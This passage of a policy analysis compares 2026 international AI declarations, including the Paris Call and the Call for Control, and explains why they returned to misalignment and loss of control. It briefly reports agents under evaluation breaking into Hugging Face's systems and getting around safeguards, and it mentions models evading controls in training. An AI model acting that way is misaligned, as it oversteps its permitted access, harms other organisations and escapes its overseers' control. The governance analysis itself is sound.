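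Nothing in the Paris Call would stop the release of an AI system. The participants cite the companies' Seoul commitments as groundwork but do not repeat the promise to hold back a system that is too risky, and they set no threshold or date. According to Open Magazine, Macron named three priorities after the meeting: accountability for developers, independent public assessments and faster alerts about serious incidents. On accountability, at least, the Call mostly describes laws that countries have yet to write.

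CeSIA's criticism applies to almost every declaration since 2017, though, and the Paris Call does fairly well compared with the others. A company that signed it would now be going against the text if it discovered a model evading its controls in training and told no one. The Bletchley declaration contained no promises from companies.

### What brought the subject back?

Four causes are plausible, and they can be told apart to some extent by the order in which the wording changed.

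| Date | Text | Risk from malicious people | Risk from the systems themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | G7 digital ministers' declaration | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | "Design flaws" |
| 17 June | G7 leaders' growth statement | Not specified | Not specified |
| 21 September | Call for Control | Not specified | Systems that get around safeguards and break into others |
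| 20 October | G7 chair's statement | As in May | Unintended behavior that could lead to loss of control |
| 9 November | Paris Call | As in October, with nuclear weapons added | "Model misalignment, including loss of control" |

The summer's incidents best explain the last column. The G7's ministers had written about design flaws before them, but afterwards three texts in under two months dealt with systems that do what nobody wanted. The Call for Control says that recent events prompted it. The Paris Call, which both OpenAI and Hugging Face signed, does not, but several of its details closely fit the OpenAI case. Its shutdown promise covers "training and internal use", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation and not on sale. The participants also wanted companies to share information about control incidents, which would have been useful to Hugging Face.

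It was argued in New Delhi that governments could relax because the worst had not happened. An incident later brought control and misalignment back into discussion, as we would expect if that belief had helped to push them out.

Misuse returned earlier, because cyber capabilities were growing. The ministers were already worried about malicious cyber activity in May, and the leaders at Evian turned to their financial cyber experts "in light of the recent developments" in frontier models. Without an incident, the leaders might have left that worry to banks and regulators. The two causes overlap, because agents can only break into another company's systems if they are good at finding flaws.

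Dependence on American models helps explain who became interested in control. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described AI as taking center stage at the G7 in Evian. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that because Europeans and Americans use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, citizens and companies on both sides needed to be able to use the best models with confidence, B.T. reports. She endorsed the Call for Control three months later.

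Both texts reflect the interest in access. The Call advocates stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and the Paris text says advanced AI should be "widely available to all". But losing access to a model gives a government no particular reason to write about misalignment, and governments that resented American power might equally have written about European computer chips.

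Campaigners supplied the wording and the occasions. Stubb and Støre organized support for the Call, and Finland and Norway then endorsed the Paris text. Bengio, whose UN panel had analyzed the Hugging Face incident, attended the Paris meeting and endorsed its text through LawZero, a research organization he founded. The Call also cites warnings from "leading scientists and executives" that AI may develop faster than people can manage it, so its endorsers acknowledged being influenced.

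Yet many of the same people had issued the same warnings throughout 2025 and on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit, and governments left them out of their declarations. The break-in seems to have made the difference, with campaigners ready to use it. It helped that the wording already existed, so nobody had to invent a term in the weeks between the break-in and the Call.

This comparison is imperfect because the autumn meetings were devoted to AI risk, which left more room for specific dangers, whereas the ministers in May also had small businesses, energy and children to discuss.

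### What the United States would accept

Throughout, the American government treated some frontier models as dangerous. Otherwise, it probably wouldn't have cut off its closest allies' access to two of them. It preferred to judge the danger alone and then offer access to partners it trusted. At a meeting it hosted in North Carolina in early September, G20 innovation ministers urged countries not to hinder new technology with regulation, according to Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026).

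The United States engaged with the European efforts, taking part in the G7 ministers' call in October and sending its treasury secretary to Paris in November. Sending a finance official fits how the leaders had assigned the subject at Evian. But the United States is on neither list of countries that endorsed the Paris Call.

The G7's foreign ministers met in Paris at the same time, on 9 and 10 November, and agreed on a declaration that the American secretary of state also endorsed. The FCDO's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026) begins with Ukraine and the Middle East. According to the summary in Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026), the ministers warned that malicious actors could use AI for cyberattacks and crime, and stressed the need for stronger security in AI governance. The summary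 does not mention misalignment or loss of control.

If the ministers did leave those words out, the contrast would be striking, because within two days in the same city, nine governments without the United States wrote about misaligned models while seven governments including it wrote about criminals. But a news summary is weak evidence of an omission, and foreign ministers deal more with hostile people than with faulty machines anyway.

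### The same host twice

Macron had also hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, whose organizers left severe risks out of the first known draft. Twenty-one months later, he warned of "real risks" to security and obtained a text that names loss of control, so the 2025 omission did not reflect a settled French objection to the subject.

France's aims had changed less than its wording. The Paris Call describes its ambition as "the necessary foundations for safe adoption", and wants independent evaluation partly to "enable wider adoption of AI". Macron had already argued in 2025 that AI needed rules to move forward. The text also protects "the benefits of open-weight development", which matters to Mistral. In early 2025, France saw European regulation and a shortage of investment as the obstacles to adoption. By late 2026, it also saw obstacles in models that might break into a customer's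 computers and an ally that might switch the models off.

The guest list also changed. In 2025 France sought agreement among about sixty governments, including China and India, and had hoped the United States would join them. In 2026 it invited a handful of leaders, most of whom had already endorsed a similar text or came from countries with their own safety institutes. A host can get sharp wording by inviting fewer leaders, but the resulting declaration binds countries that weren't invited even less than it binds those that attended.

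The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France at the start of 2027 and will write the first draft of the next communiqué.
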